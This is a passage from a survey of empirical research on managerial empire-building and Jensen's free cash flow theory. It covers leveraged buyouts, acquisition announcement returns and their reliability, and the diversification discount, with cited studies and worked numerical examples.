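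Steven Kaplan tested this in *The Effects of Management Buyouts on Operating Performance and Value* (1989). He studied 76 large buyouts of listed American companies completed between 1980 and 1986. The median company's debt rose from 18% to 88% of its capital. Over the next three years, operating income rose by 10% to 20% relative to sales. Capital spending fell, and the cash left after capital spending rose by about 40% relative to sales. Among companies whose later value Kaplan could establish, the median market-adjusted increase in value was 77%, measured from two months before the buyout was announced.

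Jensen would expect this, but it is hard to say how much of it was due to debt. A buyout also gives managers many more shares and gives control of the board to people with a lot of money at stake. Either change might have improved performance even without debt. Lower capital spending is ambiguous too, since a company that can't afford its good projects also spends less.

Managers might also have arranged buyouts when they knew that profits were about to rise. Kaplan considered this possibility, which would mean that the old shareholders had sold too cheaply. He found two facts that don't fit well with it. Profits after the buyouts fell short of the forecasts the companies had published beforehand, and many well-informed insiders had sold their shares instead of joining the buyers.

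Lichtenberg and Siegel (1989), in *The Effects of Leveraged Buyouts on Productivity*, used census data on factories instead of company accounts. They followed about 1,100 manufacturing plants that went through buyouts between 1981 and 1986. Productivity, measured as output relative to all the inputs used, grew significantly faster in these plants than in others in the same industry. Simply cutting investment wouldn't have this effect. The plants also spent much less on office and supervisory staff relative to production workers after the buyouts. Williamson's model predicts surplus spending of this kind on staff.

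The later buyouts of the 1980s went less well. According to Kaplan and Stein, annual deal value rose from under $1 billion in 1980 to over $60 billion in 1988, then fell to less than $20 billion in 1989. As the boom went on, managers invested a smaller share of their own wealth in the new company. Kaplan and Stein concluded that investors could have foreseen lower returns and more financial distress from the later deals. Roughly a third of buyouts completed after 1985 later defaulted, according to Holmström and Kaplan's *Corporate Governance and Merger Activity in the United States* (2001).

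A company can improve and still default on a loan that was too large, but these defaults do suggest that the early results came partly from choosing suitable companies at sensible prices. Guo, Hotchkiss and Song, in *Do Buyouts (Still) Create Value?* (2011), studied American buyouts completed between 1990 and 2006 and found that the companies' operating performance improved only slightly more than that of similar companies, if at all. By then, listed companies may have adopted many of the same practices, leaving less waste to remove.

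### What companies do with a windfall

The most obvious test of Jensen's theory is whether companies with more cash invest more. Many studies have found that they do, but this is weak evidence for the theory. A company with good products will have both plenty of cash and good reasons to expand. Even if the cash itself causes the extra investment, the company may have been investing too little before, because outsiders didn't understand its worthwhile projects and wouldn't lend for them.

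In *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (1994), Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer studied 11 American companies that had received large sums from winning or settling lawsuits. They wanted cash that was unrelated to a company's prospects, and these suits concerned past events, so the money had little bearing on what the companies should do next. Most of the companies also had poor investment opportunities, judging by their stock market value relative to the cost of replacing their assets.

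The companies typically spent the money, largely on buying other companies, often in unrelated industries. A company run for its shareholders and with nothing good to invest in would have paid the money out to them instead. The study concluded that the managers were trying to keep their companies alive and independent, with themselves in charge. This motive is related to wanting a bigger company but isn't quite the same, since a manager whose main business is dying may buy another just to have something to run.

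Eleven companies is a very small sample, and companies that win enormous lawsuits may be unusual in other ways. The result also shouldn't be extended to companies with good prospects. Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen, in *Sticking It Out* (1994), studied small-business owners who received inheritances and found that their businesses became more likely to survive and grew faster. These owners were spending their own money, so the extra investment can't have come from a conflict between managers and shareholders.

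Scott Richardson attempted a much broader measurement in *Over-investment of Free Cash Flow* (2006), using about 58,000 annual observations of American companies from 1988 to 2002. He estimated how much a company would normally invest in a year, given its growth prospects, age, size, debt, cash and other characteristics, and counted anything above this as over-investment. He defined free cash flow as the cash a company generated beyond what it needed to maintain its assets and make the expected new investments. Over-investment was concentrated in the companies with the most free cash flow. The average company with positive free cash flow over-invested about 20% of it and kept most of the rest as financial assets.

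Richardson's "over-investment" is investment that his estimate doesn't explain. If the estimate misses a company's excellent new product, the factory built to make it counts as waste. Companies with such products also tend to have a lot of cash, which could produce the same pattern. The method can also miss waste, because it estimates normal investment from what companies actually do. If they all spend 10% too much, it treats that as normal. His figures give a rough idea of where to look, but the 20% isn't a reliable measure of the money lost.

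Blanchard and colleagues' study is better designed, while Richardson's has a larger sample. Given both studies and the evidence from the oil industry, some cash-rich companies with poor prospects probably waste money on expansion. This evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that companies in general invest too much.

### Payouts since the 1980s

Many large companies pay shareholders enormous sums without a buyout or a crisis. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz (2004), in *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity*, estimated how much cash the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002 would have held if they had never paid dividends. The total was $1.8 trillion, or 51% of their assets, compared with the $160 billion, or 6%, they actually held. Managers would probably have spent some of that cash, but the calculation shows how much money dividends kept out of their control.

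Payouts have grown since then. In *Why Are Corporate Payouts So High in the 2000s?*, Kahle and Stulz (2020) attribute 37% of the increase in annual payouts to higher corporate income and 63% to companies paying out a larger part of it. Critics of share buybacks worry that payouts come at the expense of investment. Kahle and Stulz found that capital spending had fallen, but by similar amounts in companies that made payouts and companies that didn't.

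A payout also doesn't always shrink what the manager controls. Farre-Mensa, Michaely and Schmalz (2025) point out in *Financing Payouts* that companies often raise outside money in the same period that they make payouts. If a company borrows 40 and pays out 40, the manager has as much to spend this year as before. The discipline comes later, when the loan falls due. Borrowing to fund a payout is therefore very close to the exchange of debt for shares that Jensen recommended. If the company sells 40 of new shares instead, it makes no new commitment, although the manager has at least had to persuade investors to buy them.

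Damodaran points out in *Data Update 8 for 2026* that money in treasury bills earns a fair return for its risk, so its net present value is zero and holding it is not in itself a loss. Shareholders who trust the managers may be content to leave it there. The danger is that managers might later spend it badly, so a large cash balance is more worrying in a declining company with a history of bad acquisitions than in a well-run one.

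Two assessments from 2025 treat Jensen's argument as a turning point. In one of them, *Agency cost of free cash flow, capital allocation, and payouts*, DeAngelo, Kahle and Skinner (2025) credit the argument with transforming how economists understand payouts. They also observe that companies mature enough to distribute cash now dominate the American stock market by both value and earnings. Jensen thought payouts mattered most for these companies, so whether they waste cash is an important question. Their dominance doesn't show that they do, and their high payouts are a reason to think that many don't.

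Stulz is similarly admiring, and notes that Jensen's hugely influential papers on the subject never went through a referee. He also describes a 1993 address in which Jensen took the idea further, calculating that General Motors had spent $100 billion more on research and capital equipment during the 1980s than it gained in value. The figure is startling but needs care, because some of the spending just kept existing factories running, and the company's value also depended on Japanese competitors and many other factors. A company can invest sensibly and still lose value, if it would have lost even more without the investment.

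According to Stulz, Jensen thought listed companies still suited businesses whose profitable opportunities exceeded the cash they generated. He considered them unsuitable for slow-growing industries with more cash than they could use, where he preferred buyouts.

### Two meanings of free cash flow

Financial reports define "free cash flow" differently from Jensen. The accounting figure is a company's cash from operations minus all its capital spending, while Jensen's subtracts only the spending on good investments. Suppose a company earns 100 in cash and spends it all on new plants. Its accounting free cash flow is zero. If every plant was a good investment, Jensen's figure is also zero. But if the good plants cost only 60, Jensen's figure is 40, which the manager has wasted on bad plants. The accounting figure is still zero, so an empire-builder who spends everything will always appear to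 have no free cash flow.

This matters for the spending on AI data centres in 2026. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) reports that capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew by an average of 60% in 2025, while revenue grew by 16.5%. It projects growth of 80% and 15.5% for 2026 if the companies carry out their plans, and free cash flow in the accounting sense is falling. An empire-builder could produce these numbers, but so could a company that correctly expects strong demand, because it has to build a data centre before it can sell computing from it. If the projects are good and cost more than the company earns, it has no free cash flow in Jensen's sense and his theory doesn't apply. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* offers rivalry as another explanation. A company with no competitors in AI would learn from each data centre before building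 the next, but companies in a race don't have time. To show empire-building, one would need evidence that the data centres are worth less than they cost, and reason to think that the managers built them for size, not because they misjudged demand or feared falling behind.

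## From 1990: acquisitions and how to tell whether they create value

Buying another company is the fastest way to make a firm bigger. Acquisitions are also easier to study than plant construction, because each deal has a price and an announcement date, and if the buyer is listed, researchers can measure how its share price responds to the announcement. From about 1990, acquisitions became the main evidence for empire-building.

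Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1990), in *Do Managerial Objectives Drive Bad Acquisitions?*, studied 326 American acquisitions made between 1975 and 1987. Buyers had lower and mostly negative announcement returns when they moved into a new industry, when the target was growing fast, and when their managers had performed poorly before the deal. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny suggest that managers' personal aims may have driven such deals. Buying a fast-growing company makes the buyer grow too, and entering a new industry gives managers somewhere to go if the old one is declining. But fast-growing companies are easy to overvalue, and managers who ran their own business badly may also be bad at choosing acquisitions.

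Lang, Stulz and Walkling's *A Test of the Free Cash Flow Hypothesis* (1991) examines Jensen's theory using successful tender offers, in which a buyer offers to purchase shares directly from the target's shareholders. It sorts the buyers by Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. A low q suggests that a company has few good projects left. Among low-q buyers, those with more cash flow had significantly lower announcement returns, while high-q buyers showed no such relationship. This is stronger evidence for the theory than a general link between cash and bad deals, because any other explanation would have to account for why cash matters only in companies with poor prospects.

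In *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions*, Harford (1999) studied 487 acquisitions from 1977 to 1993. Companies that held more cash than they seemed to need were more likely than others to attempt acquisitions, and their deals lost shareholders seven cents for every excess dollar of cash. These buyers were also more likely to diversify, and their targets were less likely to attract other bidders. After the mergers, the buyers' operating performance declined abnormally.

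Later studies of cash-rich buyers have conflicting results. Oler (2007), in *Does acquirer cash level predict post-acquisition returns?*, found that buyers with more cash had lower share and operating returns after the deal, so investors' first reaction had been too mild. But Gao and Mohamed (2018), in *Cash-rich acquirers do not always make bad acquisitions*, found that cash-rich buyers did better on average than cash-poor ones, in both the short and long term. This result came mainly from companies that had trouble raising money elsewhere. Such a company has to save up before it can buy anything, so its cash may be a sign that its managers know of a good target.

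Lie and Liu (2018), in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions*, suggest another reason investors might dislike these deals. If a company has plenty of cash but pays for an acquisition with its own shares, investors may suspect that its managers think the shares are overpriced. The share price then falls, even if the target is a good buy. They conclude that their results are inconsistent with the common belief that cash leads companies into value-destroying acquisitions.

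### The $240 billion loss

The largest losses came at the end of the 1990s. *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, 2003) adds up the changes in American buyers' market value over the three days around each acquisition announcement. From 1998 to 2001, the buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion, or 12 cents for every dollar spent on acquisitions. From 1980 to 1990, they lost only $4 billion.

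Overpaying for targets can't fully explain the buyers' losses here. Overpaying only moves money from the buyer's shareholders to the target's, but where the target was also a listed company, the combined value of buyers and targets fell by $134 billion.

The average announcement return in those four years was nonetheless positive, at 0.69%. This is possible because an average of percentages gives a small company the same weight as a large one. If nine buyers worth $1 billion each rise 2% and one worth $100 billion falls 5%, the average return is +1.3%, but shareholders as a group lose $4.8 billion.

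The real figures were similarly lopsided. Out of 4,136 acquisitions, 87 lost the buyer's shareholders more than $1 billion each, for a total of $397 billion. The other 4,049 together gained shareholders $157 billion. A few very large companies accounted for the whole net loss, so the evidence doesn't suggest that acquisitions in general were a waste of money, even in the worst years on record.

These companies had extremely high stock market valuations. Investors had reacted well to their earlier acquisitions, but their deals after the big loss no longer increased shareholders' wealth. Moeller and colleagues thought this fitted Jensen's later suggestion that a very high share price lets managers keep buying when they have run out of good targets.

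But the average loss is suspiciously large. The 87 buyers lost an average of $2.31 of market value for every dollar they spent, though the median loss was $0.73. A company that pays $1 for a worthless business loses $1, so to lose $2.31 it would also have to damage its existing business, or investors would have to lower their estimate of what that business was worth. Moeller and colleagues thought investors' reassessment of the buyers probably explained part of the loss. The buyers performed very poorly afterwards, but an overvalued company would also disappoint its shareholders once they noticed it was overvalued, even if it bought nothing.

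### Managers who believe in the deal

In *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers* (1986), Richard Roll had already argued that bad acquisitions can happen because buyers overestimate their targets, even if managers don't want a bigger company.

Suppose a listed company is worth exactly its market price of 100, and five possible buyers estimate its value at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. Their average estimate is correct. But the first three won't bid, because the target's shareholders would want more than 100. The other two bid against each other, and the one who estimated 120 wins at slightly over 110. The winner loses a little more than 10, and the target's shareholders gain the same amount. A sensible bidder would realise that winning is a sign of having guessed too high and would bid less, but a bidder with what Roll calls hubris does not.

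Malmendier and Tate tested a version of this idea in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*. They classified chief executives as overconfident if they stayed exposed to their own company by holding stock options until expiry. The overconfident executives made more acquisitions than others, particularly diversifying ones, and the difference was largest in companies with plenty of cash. Investors also reacted more negatively to their bids.

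This makes it harder to treat the earlier studies as proof of empire-building. Overconfident managers also buy more when they have cash, so the link between cash and bad deals could reflect either overconfidence or empire-building. The same is true of the link between diversification and bad deals.

To tell whether a manager overestimated the target's value or wanted a larger company, researchers would need to know what the manager privately thought the target was worth when making the offer. They rarely see such estimates, and the ones in board papers may be there to win approval.

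How managers invest their own money is better evidence, since those who believe in the company will be happy to keep their money in it. But insider-trading laws limit managers' trades just before a deal, so researchers have to rely on long-term habits such as holding options.

The form of payment can also help distinguish overconfidence from empire-building. A manager who thinks the company's shares are underpriced will prefer to pay with cash or debt. An empire-builder with a realistic view of the shares has no objection to using them, and will gladly do so if they are overpriced. This is only a partial test, because a manager can be right about the company's own shares and still overestimate the target.

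A manager's record gives mixed evidence about whether overconfidence explains a bad acquisition. Overconfidence seems most likely after a run of successes, and the companies with the biggest losses of 1998 to 2001 had just had one. This explanation fits less well for the managers in Morck and colleagues' study who had performed poorly. They may have been trying to save their jobs by buying a better business. Overconfidence and self-interest can also occur together, since a manager who badly wants a deal will probably find it easier to believe in it.

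### Competition for targets

Buyers can also earn very little on acquisitions even if their managers make no mistakes and care only about shareholders. Suppose a target is worth 100 on its own. One buyer could make it worth 130, and the next-best buyer could make it worth 110. The first buyer wins by paying just over 110 and keeps nearly 20. If the rival could instead make the target worth 128, the first buyer would pay just over 128 and keep less than 2. The merger creates 30 in both cases, but in the second the target's shareholders get almost all of it.

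*Bidder-Specific Synergies and the Evolution of Acquirer Returns* (Dessaint, Eckbo and Golubov, 2023) uses this reasoning to explain why average announcement returns stayed flat and close to zero across 23,553 deals by 5,356 American buyers between 1981 and 2017. Directors and executives have become better educated since the 1980s, and the governance of listed companies seems to have improved, so one would expect acquisitions to have improved too.

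They then compared each buyer's deals only with its other deals. On this basis, announcement returns rose by as much as five percentage points relative to the 1980s. The overall average had stayed flat because companies that tended to earn low returns made up more of the later sample. Half of the buyers made their first and last deals less than about four and a half years apart, so the estimated trend over nearly four decades relies on linking many short comparisons.

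Dessaint and colleagues argue that buyers have become less distinctive. Their measures of the difference between a winning buyer and its closest potential rival fell over time, and buyers with more distinctive resources earned more. Money used to be one such resource, but it set buyers apart less as other companies found it easier to raise. Meanwhile, the total gains from mergers seem to have grown. In deals for listed targets, both the combined announcement returns and the later improvements in operating performance increased.

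If this is right, a buyer's low return is poor evidence of empire-building. It might only mean that several companies could have made equally good use of the target. But Harford found that cash-rich buyers had lower returns even though they faced less competition for their targets, which should have let them keep more of any gains.

Dessaint and colleagues found no support for the idea that better governance caused the rise in merger gains, so their results don't show that shareholders have become better at restraining empire-builders.

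### Does the announcement return measure the deal?

All this work relies heavily on announcement returns. Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2020), in *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, reviewed three leading finance journals from 1972 to 2021 and found that 92% of the articles that measured value creation in acquisitions used announcement returns. They then checked whether these returns predict how acquisitions turn out. Ruidi Huang joined as a coauthor of the 2026 version in the *Journal of Finance*.

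Their sample contains 47,543 announcements by listed American buyers from 1980 to 2018. Nobody can observe the true net present value of a deal, so they used several later outcomes:

- Goodwill write-downs. Goodwill is the part of the purchase price that exceeds the fair value of the target's identifiable assets, and the buyer must write it down if the target turns out to be worth less. The researchers traced these write-downs by hand for 6,128 deals and found that about 15% had a substantial one within five years. On average, the write-down came to 57% of the purchase price.
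- Profitability. They measured the buyer's return on assets after the deal, compared with its industry and its own earlier performance. They had figures covering the first three years for 28,710 deals, and figures covering years four to six for 22,577.
- Completion, meaning whether the buyer went through with the deal or withdrew.

The write-down and profitability measures had correlations with each other of between 0.13 and 0.67, but their correlations with announcement returns were all between −0.01 and 0.01. Announcement returns predicted whether deals were completed, but only very weakly. The researchers tried different time windows, industries, decades and types of deal, then searched thousands of combinations of characteristics, but found no group in which announcement returns consistently predicted how deals turned out.

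Later outcomes were partly predictable. The deal's relative size, the method of payment, the buyer's finances and industry, and the year together explained 8% to 11% of the variation in later profitability. Adding the announcement return didn't explain any more of it.

Over five years, the share returns of buyers whose deals looked best on these basic facts beat those of buyers whose deals looked worst by 8% to 11%. Sorting deals by announcement return instead gave a difference of at most 3%.

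Two of Microsoft's acquisitions show what may be going wrong. When it announced the $68 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in 2022, its announcement return was 2.42%. Multiplied by Microsoft's market value, that is a gain of $55.3 billion. When it bought CyberX for $160 million in 2020, the announcement return was 2.25%, which implies a gain of $33.5 billion, about 200 times the price. It is hard to believe that CyberX's owners sold their company for half a percent of what it was worth to Microsoft.

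The researchers repeated this calculation for 140 acquisitions by the networking company Cisco. In 128 of them, the implied gain or loss was larger than the price of the target. Across the whole sample, this happened in about 27% of deals, whether the announcement return was positive or negative.

Ben-David and colleagues think the buyer's share price reacts mostly to news about the buyer itself. They write the change in the buyer's market value as NPV + X, where NPV is the net present value of the deal and X is the effect of whatever else investors learn about the buyer. Suppose a drug company worth 1,000 announces an acquisition because its own research has failed. If the failure lowers its value by 50 and the acquisition has a net present value of 10, the share price falls by 4%, and a researcher who ignores X will wrongly conclude that the acquisition destroyed value.

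If X is large, cancelling a deal shouldn't reliably undo the first reaction. In a sample of 2,141 withdrawn deals, buyers with a negative announcement return had a positive return on withdrawal in only 53% of cases, and those with a positive announcement return had a negative one on withdrawal in 55%. Both figures are close to chance, although a withdrawal can also bring fresh news about the buyer.

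They also found that the size of the change in the buyer's market value depended six to thirteen times more on the size of the buyer than on the size of the deal. Random price movements would produce the same pattern, because a large company's market value moves by billions of dollars in an ordinary week. They would also explain the Microsoft and Cisco cases. This noise makes the announcement return useless for judging a single small deal, but it should mostly cancel out in the average of a thousand deals.

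### Noise or bias?

So it matters whether X is just noise. A rough calculation, not from the paper, shows how much noise could explain. Suppose a typical deal costs 5% of the buyer's value, and the net present values of such deals vary by about 20% of the price. The deals would then move buyers' share prices by about 1%. Three-day announcement returns in the sample have a standard deviation of 6.6%, so their correlation with the true value of deals would be about 1/6.6 = 0.15. If later profitability has a correlation of 0.3 with true value, its correlation with announcement returns should be about 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045.

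That correlation is tiny, but it would be easy to detect with 28,710 deals, since chance would rarely produce one above about 0.01. The actual correlation was 0.003. Under less generous assumptions, though, the expected correlation falls to about 0.01, which the test could easily miss. Noise might therefore explain why announcement returns fail to show which individual deals create value.

Random error doesn't explain as well why announcement returns fail to predict later outcomes for groups of deals. The researchers divided acquisitions into 16 groups by method of payment, size of buyer, relative size of the deal, and whether the target was listed. The group with the highest average announcement return, 2.8%, consisted of small buyers making relatively large purchases of unlisted companies without paying entirely in cash. A quarter of these deals ended in a substantial write-down, the worst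 rate of any group, and later profitability was below average. The group with the lowest announcement return, −2.6%, ranked around the middle on later outcomes. Random errors should largely cancel within each group, so this pattern looks more like bias.

There doesn't seem to be a published reply to the 2026 paper yet, but one obvious objection is that write-downs record failures and don't capture successes. Suppose a purchase costs 100 and has a 25% chance of being worth 20 and a 75% chance of being worth 140. It is worth 110 on average, although a quarter of such deals will end in a write-down. A safer purchase at the same price, with a 10% chance of being worth 80 and a 90% chance of being worth 100, is worth 98 on average. Counting write-downs would favour the safer purchase even though it loses money on average. Managers also have some discretion over when to admit a loss.

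Profitability has a different weakness. A buyer that pays a high but fair price for a young, growing company adds a lot to its assets immediately but little to its profits for several years. Measuring profitability in years four to six reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The outcome measures have different faults but give similar results, so they are less likely to all be misleading.

Investors may also have expected the deal. If a deal will add 10 to a buyer's value and investors already think it 60% likely, the announcement adds only 4. *The Real Merger Gains* (2021) criticises earlier studies for typically assuming that nobody could predict a merger, although merger negotiations leak. This is another reason to distrust announcement returns, but probably not the main one. When Ben-David and colleagues removed rumoured deals, deals by frequent buyers and deals in industries with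 recent mergers, announcement returns were no more reliable for the remaining deals.

### Which findings survive

Morck and colleagues based all their findings on announcement returns. Ben-David and colleagues found that diversifying acquisitions also do worse on later outcomes, which independently supports one of those findings. They didn't test whether the target was growing fast, so the finding about fast-growing targets now has little support. The finding about poor managers is especially open to doubt, because investors may take an acquisition by a struggling company as a sign that its main business is in worse shape than they thought.

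Lang and colleagues' contrast between low-q and high-q buyers also depends entirely on announcement returns. It might still be indirect evidence of empire-building. Suppose investors hope that a declining company will pay out its spare cash, and it announces an acquisition instead. They learn that the managers intend to spend the money, and the share price falls to reflect this deal and the bad ones investors now expect. Such a fall would be part of X, and it could easily exceed the price of the target. But a fall caused by bad news about the company's existing business would look the same.

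Harford's estimate of seven cents per dollar also depends on announcement returns, but his findings that cash-rich companies attempt more acquisitions and that their operating performance declines do not. Oler's results on later returns support Harford, while Gao and Mohamed's long-term results suggest the opposite. The case against cash-rich buyers is therefore weaker than it looked in 1999, but some of the evidence for it still holds.

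Shareholders lost the $240 billion of 1998 to 2001 in the sense that their shares were worth that much less three days later, but researchers can't say how much of the loss the acquisitions caused. The same is true of the smaller loss to AbbVie's shareholders when it announced the Pharmacyclics deal.

The results of Dessaint and colleagues also need careful reading, because they come mostly from announcement returns. Comparing each buyer with itself removes anything constant about that company, but it doesn't remove X, which is news and changes from one deal to the next. This objection doesn't apply to their evidence that operating performance improved more after later mergers.

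Large buyers have lower announcement returns than small ones but do better on the later outcomes. The lower returns are therefore a poor sign of empire-building, even though they are what one would expect if managers of big companies had more freedom to waste money.

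## From 1994: the discount on diversified firms and its critics

Announcement returns cover only the few days around a deal. A company's market value reflects everything it has bought or built so far, so it offers another way to look for the damage. In the mid-1990s economists began comparing companies in several industries with similar companies in just one, and the diversified companies appeared to be worth less. This gap is called the diversification discount.

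Larry Lang and René Stulz measured the discount in 1994 with Tobin's q. They compared each diversified company's q with a benchmark, which they calculated by taking the average q of single-industry firms in each division's industry and weighting these averages by the divisions' assets. A company with half its assets in an industry with an average q of 1.2 and half in one with an average of 1.8 has a benchmark of 1.5. If its own q is 1.1, its shortfall is 0.4. Villalonga reports in *Research Roundtable Discussion*, a 2003 exchange among specialists, that Lang and Stulz found average shortfalls of 0.27 to 0.54 between 1978 and 1990, when single-industry firms had an average q of about 1.5.

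### The Berger-Ofek measure

Berger and Ofek (1995), in *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value*, estimated what each division would be worth as a separate company, added up the results and compared the total with what the whole company was worth. The version based on sales works like this:

Imputed value = the sum, over all divisions, of (division's sales × median value-to-sales ratio in its industry)

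Excess value = ln(actual value / imputed value)

Value here means the market value of the shares plus the book value of the debt. The median comes from the single-industry firms in the narrowest industry category that contains at least five of them. A negative excess value is a discount and a positive one is a premium.

Take an invented company with two divisions:

| Division | Sales | Median value-to-sales ratio | Imputed value |
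|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 300 | 1.0 | 300 |
| Medical devices | 100 | 2.0 | 200 |

The imputed value is 500. If the company is actually worth 430, its excess value is ln(430/500) = −0.15, which researchers would report as a 15% discount. (The logarithm exaggerates slightly, since 430 is 14% less than 500.)

Berger and Ofek found an average value loss of 13% to 15% among diversified companies for 1986 to 1991. The loss was smaller when a company's divisions were in related industries. Villalonga calculates that a 15% discount amounted to $250 billion across the companies in their sample.

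Shareholders don't need a company to diversify for them, because they can buy shares in several companies themselves. So if a company is worth less than its parts would be separately, its managers seem to be holding it together for reasons of their own. Erdorf, Hartmann-Wendels and colleagues (2012), in *Corporate Diversification and Firm Value*, summarise the motives usually suspected: a bigger and more varied company can bring its managers power, pay and perks, reduce their personal risk, and make them harder to replace. Berger and Ofek had no doubt that the loss was real and, as Villalonga (2004) points out, later wrote that the average diversified firm had "destroyed about 15 percent of the value" of its businesses.

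John Graham, a roundtable participant, found it odd that takeovers hadn't fixed such a large and visible problem. In Marris's theory, a discount can last as long as it is smaller than the cost of a takeover. Berger and Ofek also found in 1996 that companies with larger discounts were more likely to attract buyers who broke them up.

### Cross-subsidy between divisions

Being in two industries doesn't waste money by itself. The main explanation for how diversified companies might lose value is that head office moves money from strong divisions to weak ones.

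Suppose a company has 100 to invest. Its strong division can invest up to 80 in projects worth 1.3 times their cost. Its weak division can invest 20 in projects worth 1.2 times their cost, but any further projects are worth only 0.7 times their cost. Giving 80 to the strong division and 20 to the weak one produces 104 + 24 = 128. If head office gives each division 50, the strong one produces 65 and the weak one 24 + 21 = 45, for a total of 110. The even split leaves the owners with 18 less, although the company spends 100 either way.

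Jeremy Stein argued in 1997 that chief executives can pick the winners among their divisions, much as Williamson had hoped, because they know more about them than outside investors do. Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales took the opposite view in *The Cost of Diversity* (2000). In their theory, divisions fight over resources, which distorts investment more when the divisions' prospects differ more. Consistent with this, they found that companies whose divisions had more varied opportunities tended to be worth less relative to their benchmarks.

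In the example above, the weak division is too large and the strong one is too small, but the company as a whole isn't too large. If cross-subsidy explains the discount, the empire-builders may be division managers who lobby for money, and the chief executive's failure is giving in to them. A remedy meant to stop chief executives from buying hotels to run a bigger company wouldn't necessarily solve that problem.

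Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) provides some of the best-known evidence that a company's divisions share money. Lamont found that after oil prices fell in 1986, oil companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses, mainly in those that the rest of the company had been subsidising in 1985. But Schnure, in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (1997), objected that most of these companies had plenty of cash and that few behaved as if they were short of it. If Schnure is right, they could have kept up their non-oil investment, and the link between oil money and the cuts is weaker than it looks.

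A company's divisions can become less alike because their industries change, even if its managers do nothing. In *Does diversification destroy value?* (2002), Lamont and Christopher Polk isolated these changes and found that companies lost value when their divisions' investment or cash flow diverged. This fits the cross-subsidy theory, and the managers can't have chosen the change. Villalonga objects that diversity of this kind has almost no correlation with diversification as other researchers measure it. A company can have six similar divisions or two very different ones. The result may therefore be evidence about badly matched divisions more than about diversified companies in general.

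Several studies compared the same businesses before and after their parent companies broke up, which avoids having to guess a division's prospects from those of other firms. David Denis, another roundtable participant, summarised three of these studies, all of which found that the businesses invested less efficiently under the parent than after separation. However, the companies that break up are presumably those with the most to gain from it, so the findings may not apply to companies that stay together.

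### Divisions that seem to get the right amount

Vojislav Maksimovic and Gordon Phillips came to a much more favourable conclusion in *Do Conglomerate Firms Allocate Resources Inefficiently?* (2002). They used census data on individual factories to measure each division's productivity. When demand rose in an industry, diversified companies expanded their more productive divisions there, and most of the companies grew in a way consistent with maximising profit.

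In their model, a company is better at some businesses than others, and it expands in each until further growth is no longer profitable. Simulated companies that followed this rule still traded at a discount. In Villalonga's roundtable, Maksimovic illustrated why with two strategies. One costs 10 and is worth 30, while the other costs 1,000 and is worth 1,200. A company that follows the second has a much lower q, because the strategy is worth only 1.2 times its cost instead of three times, but its owners gain 200 instead of 20.

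Judith Chevalier studied pairs of companies before they merged and found that their investment already followed the patterns other researchers had taken as signs of cross-subsidy. Separate companies can't subsidise each other, so something else must have caused the patterns.

Head offices seem to misallocate money through cross-subsidy in some companies, particularly ones that later break up, but Maksimovic and Phillips's evidence makes it hard to believe that this is typical.

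### Were these companies already different?

A company in a declining industry has more reason to diversify, and investors may have marked down its shares long before it does.

Campa and Kedia (2002), in *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, used three statistical methods to allow for this. The discount always shrank and sometimes became a premium. Villalonga's roundtable review puts their estimates at a discount of 9% to 13% before the corrections, and between zero and a 30% premium after them. Such a wide range suggests that the answer depends heavily on the method.

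The businesses that diversifying companies buy may also have been valued at a discount before the purchase. Suppose a company worth 100, exactly its imputed value, issues 40 in new shares to buy a business worth 40 with an imputed value of 50. The combined company is worth 140 against an imputed value of 150, a discount of about 7%, even though the purchase destroyed no value. Graham, Lemmon and Wolf found in *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?* that purchases of this kind accounted for about half of the fall in value among companies that added new lines of business.

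In *Does Diversification Cause the "Diversification Discount"?* (2004), Villalonga studied 150 companies that moved from one industry into several between 1978 and 1997. She first estimated how likely each company was to diversify, given its size, profitability, investment, industry and the state of the economy. She then measured how excess value changed from the year before diversification to the year after, and compared the companies that diversified with others that had seemed about as likely to diversify but hadn't. If excess value fell by 10% for the diversifiers and 7% for their matches, she would attribute only the difference of 3 percentage points to diversification.

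None of her corrected estimates was statistically significant, and she concluded that diversification doesn't destroy value on average. As a check, she built 1,000 artificial diversified companies by pairing up single-industry firms, so that no value could have been lost. Her matching methods correctly showed no significant effect. The older techniques, including one that Campa and Kedia relied on, sometimes showed a discount anyway.

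Villalonga acknowledges that matching works only if the researcher has measured everything that affects both the decision to diversify and the company's value, and she doubts that anyone has.

Philip Berger raised a deeper objection in the roundtable. An earlier version of Villalonga's study had found that signs of conflict between managers and owners helped predict which companies would diversify. If such conflicts make managers diversify badly, comparing only companies with similar conflicts may remove part of the effect Berger and Ofek were looking for. Berger also doubted Campa and Kedia's method because it used industry-wide facts to explain a measure that already adjusts for differences between industries.

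### Large old companies and small young ones

Hund, Monk and Tice argue in *The Berger-Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching* that the problem is in the measure itself. In their data, which cover 1977 to 2016, the Berger-Ofek method gives a discount of 11.5%. But the diversified companies had on average about 15 times the sales of the firms the method compared them with, and were about 3.5 times as old. Value-to-sales ratios tend to fall as companies get larger and older, probably because investors expect less growth from them.

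In their example, a company has $400 million of sales, split equally between two divisions. The method compares it with two single-industry firms with sales of $200 million each. The typical value-to-sales ratio is 1.60 for companies with $400 million of sales and 1.78 for those with $200 million. The diversified company is therefore worth $640 million, but its imputed value is 2 × 200 × 1.78 = $712 million. Its excess value is ln(1.60/1.78) = −0.107, a discount of 10.7%, even though its value is typical for its size.

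Splitting this company in two would raise the ratio to 1.78 if investors were paying for small size. If they are paying for the growth that young companies expect, the split won't raise it, because both halves would still be 60 years old.

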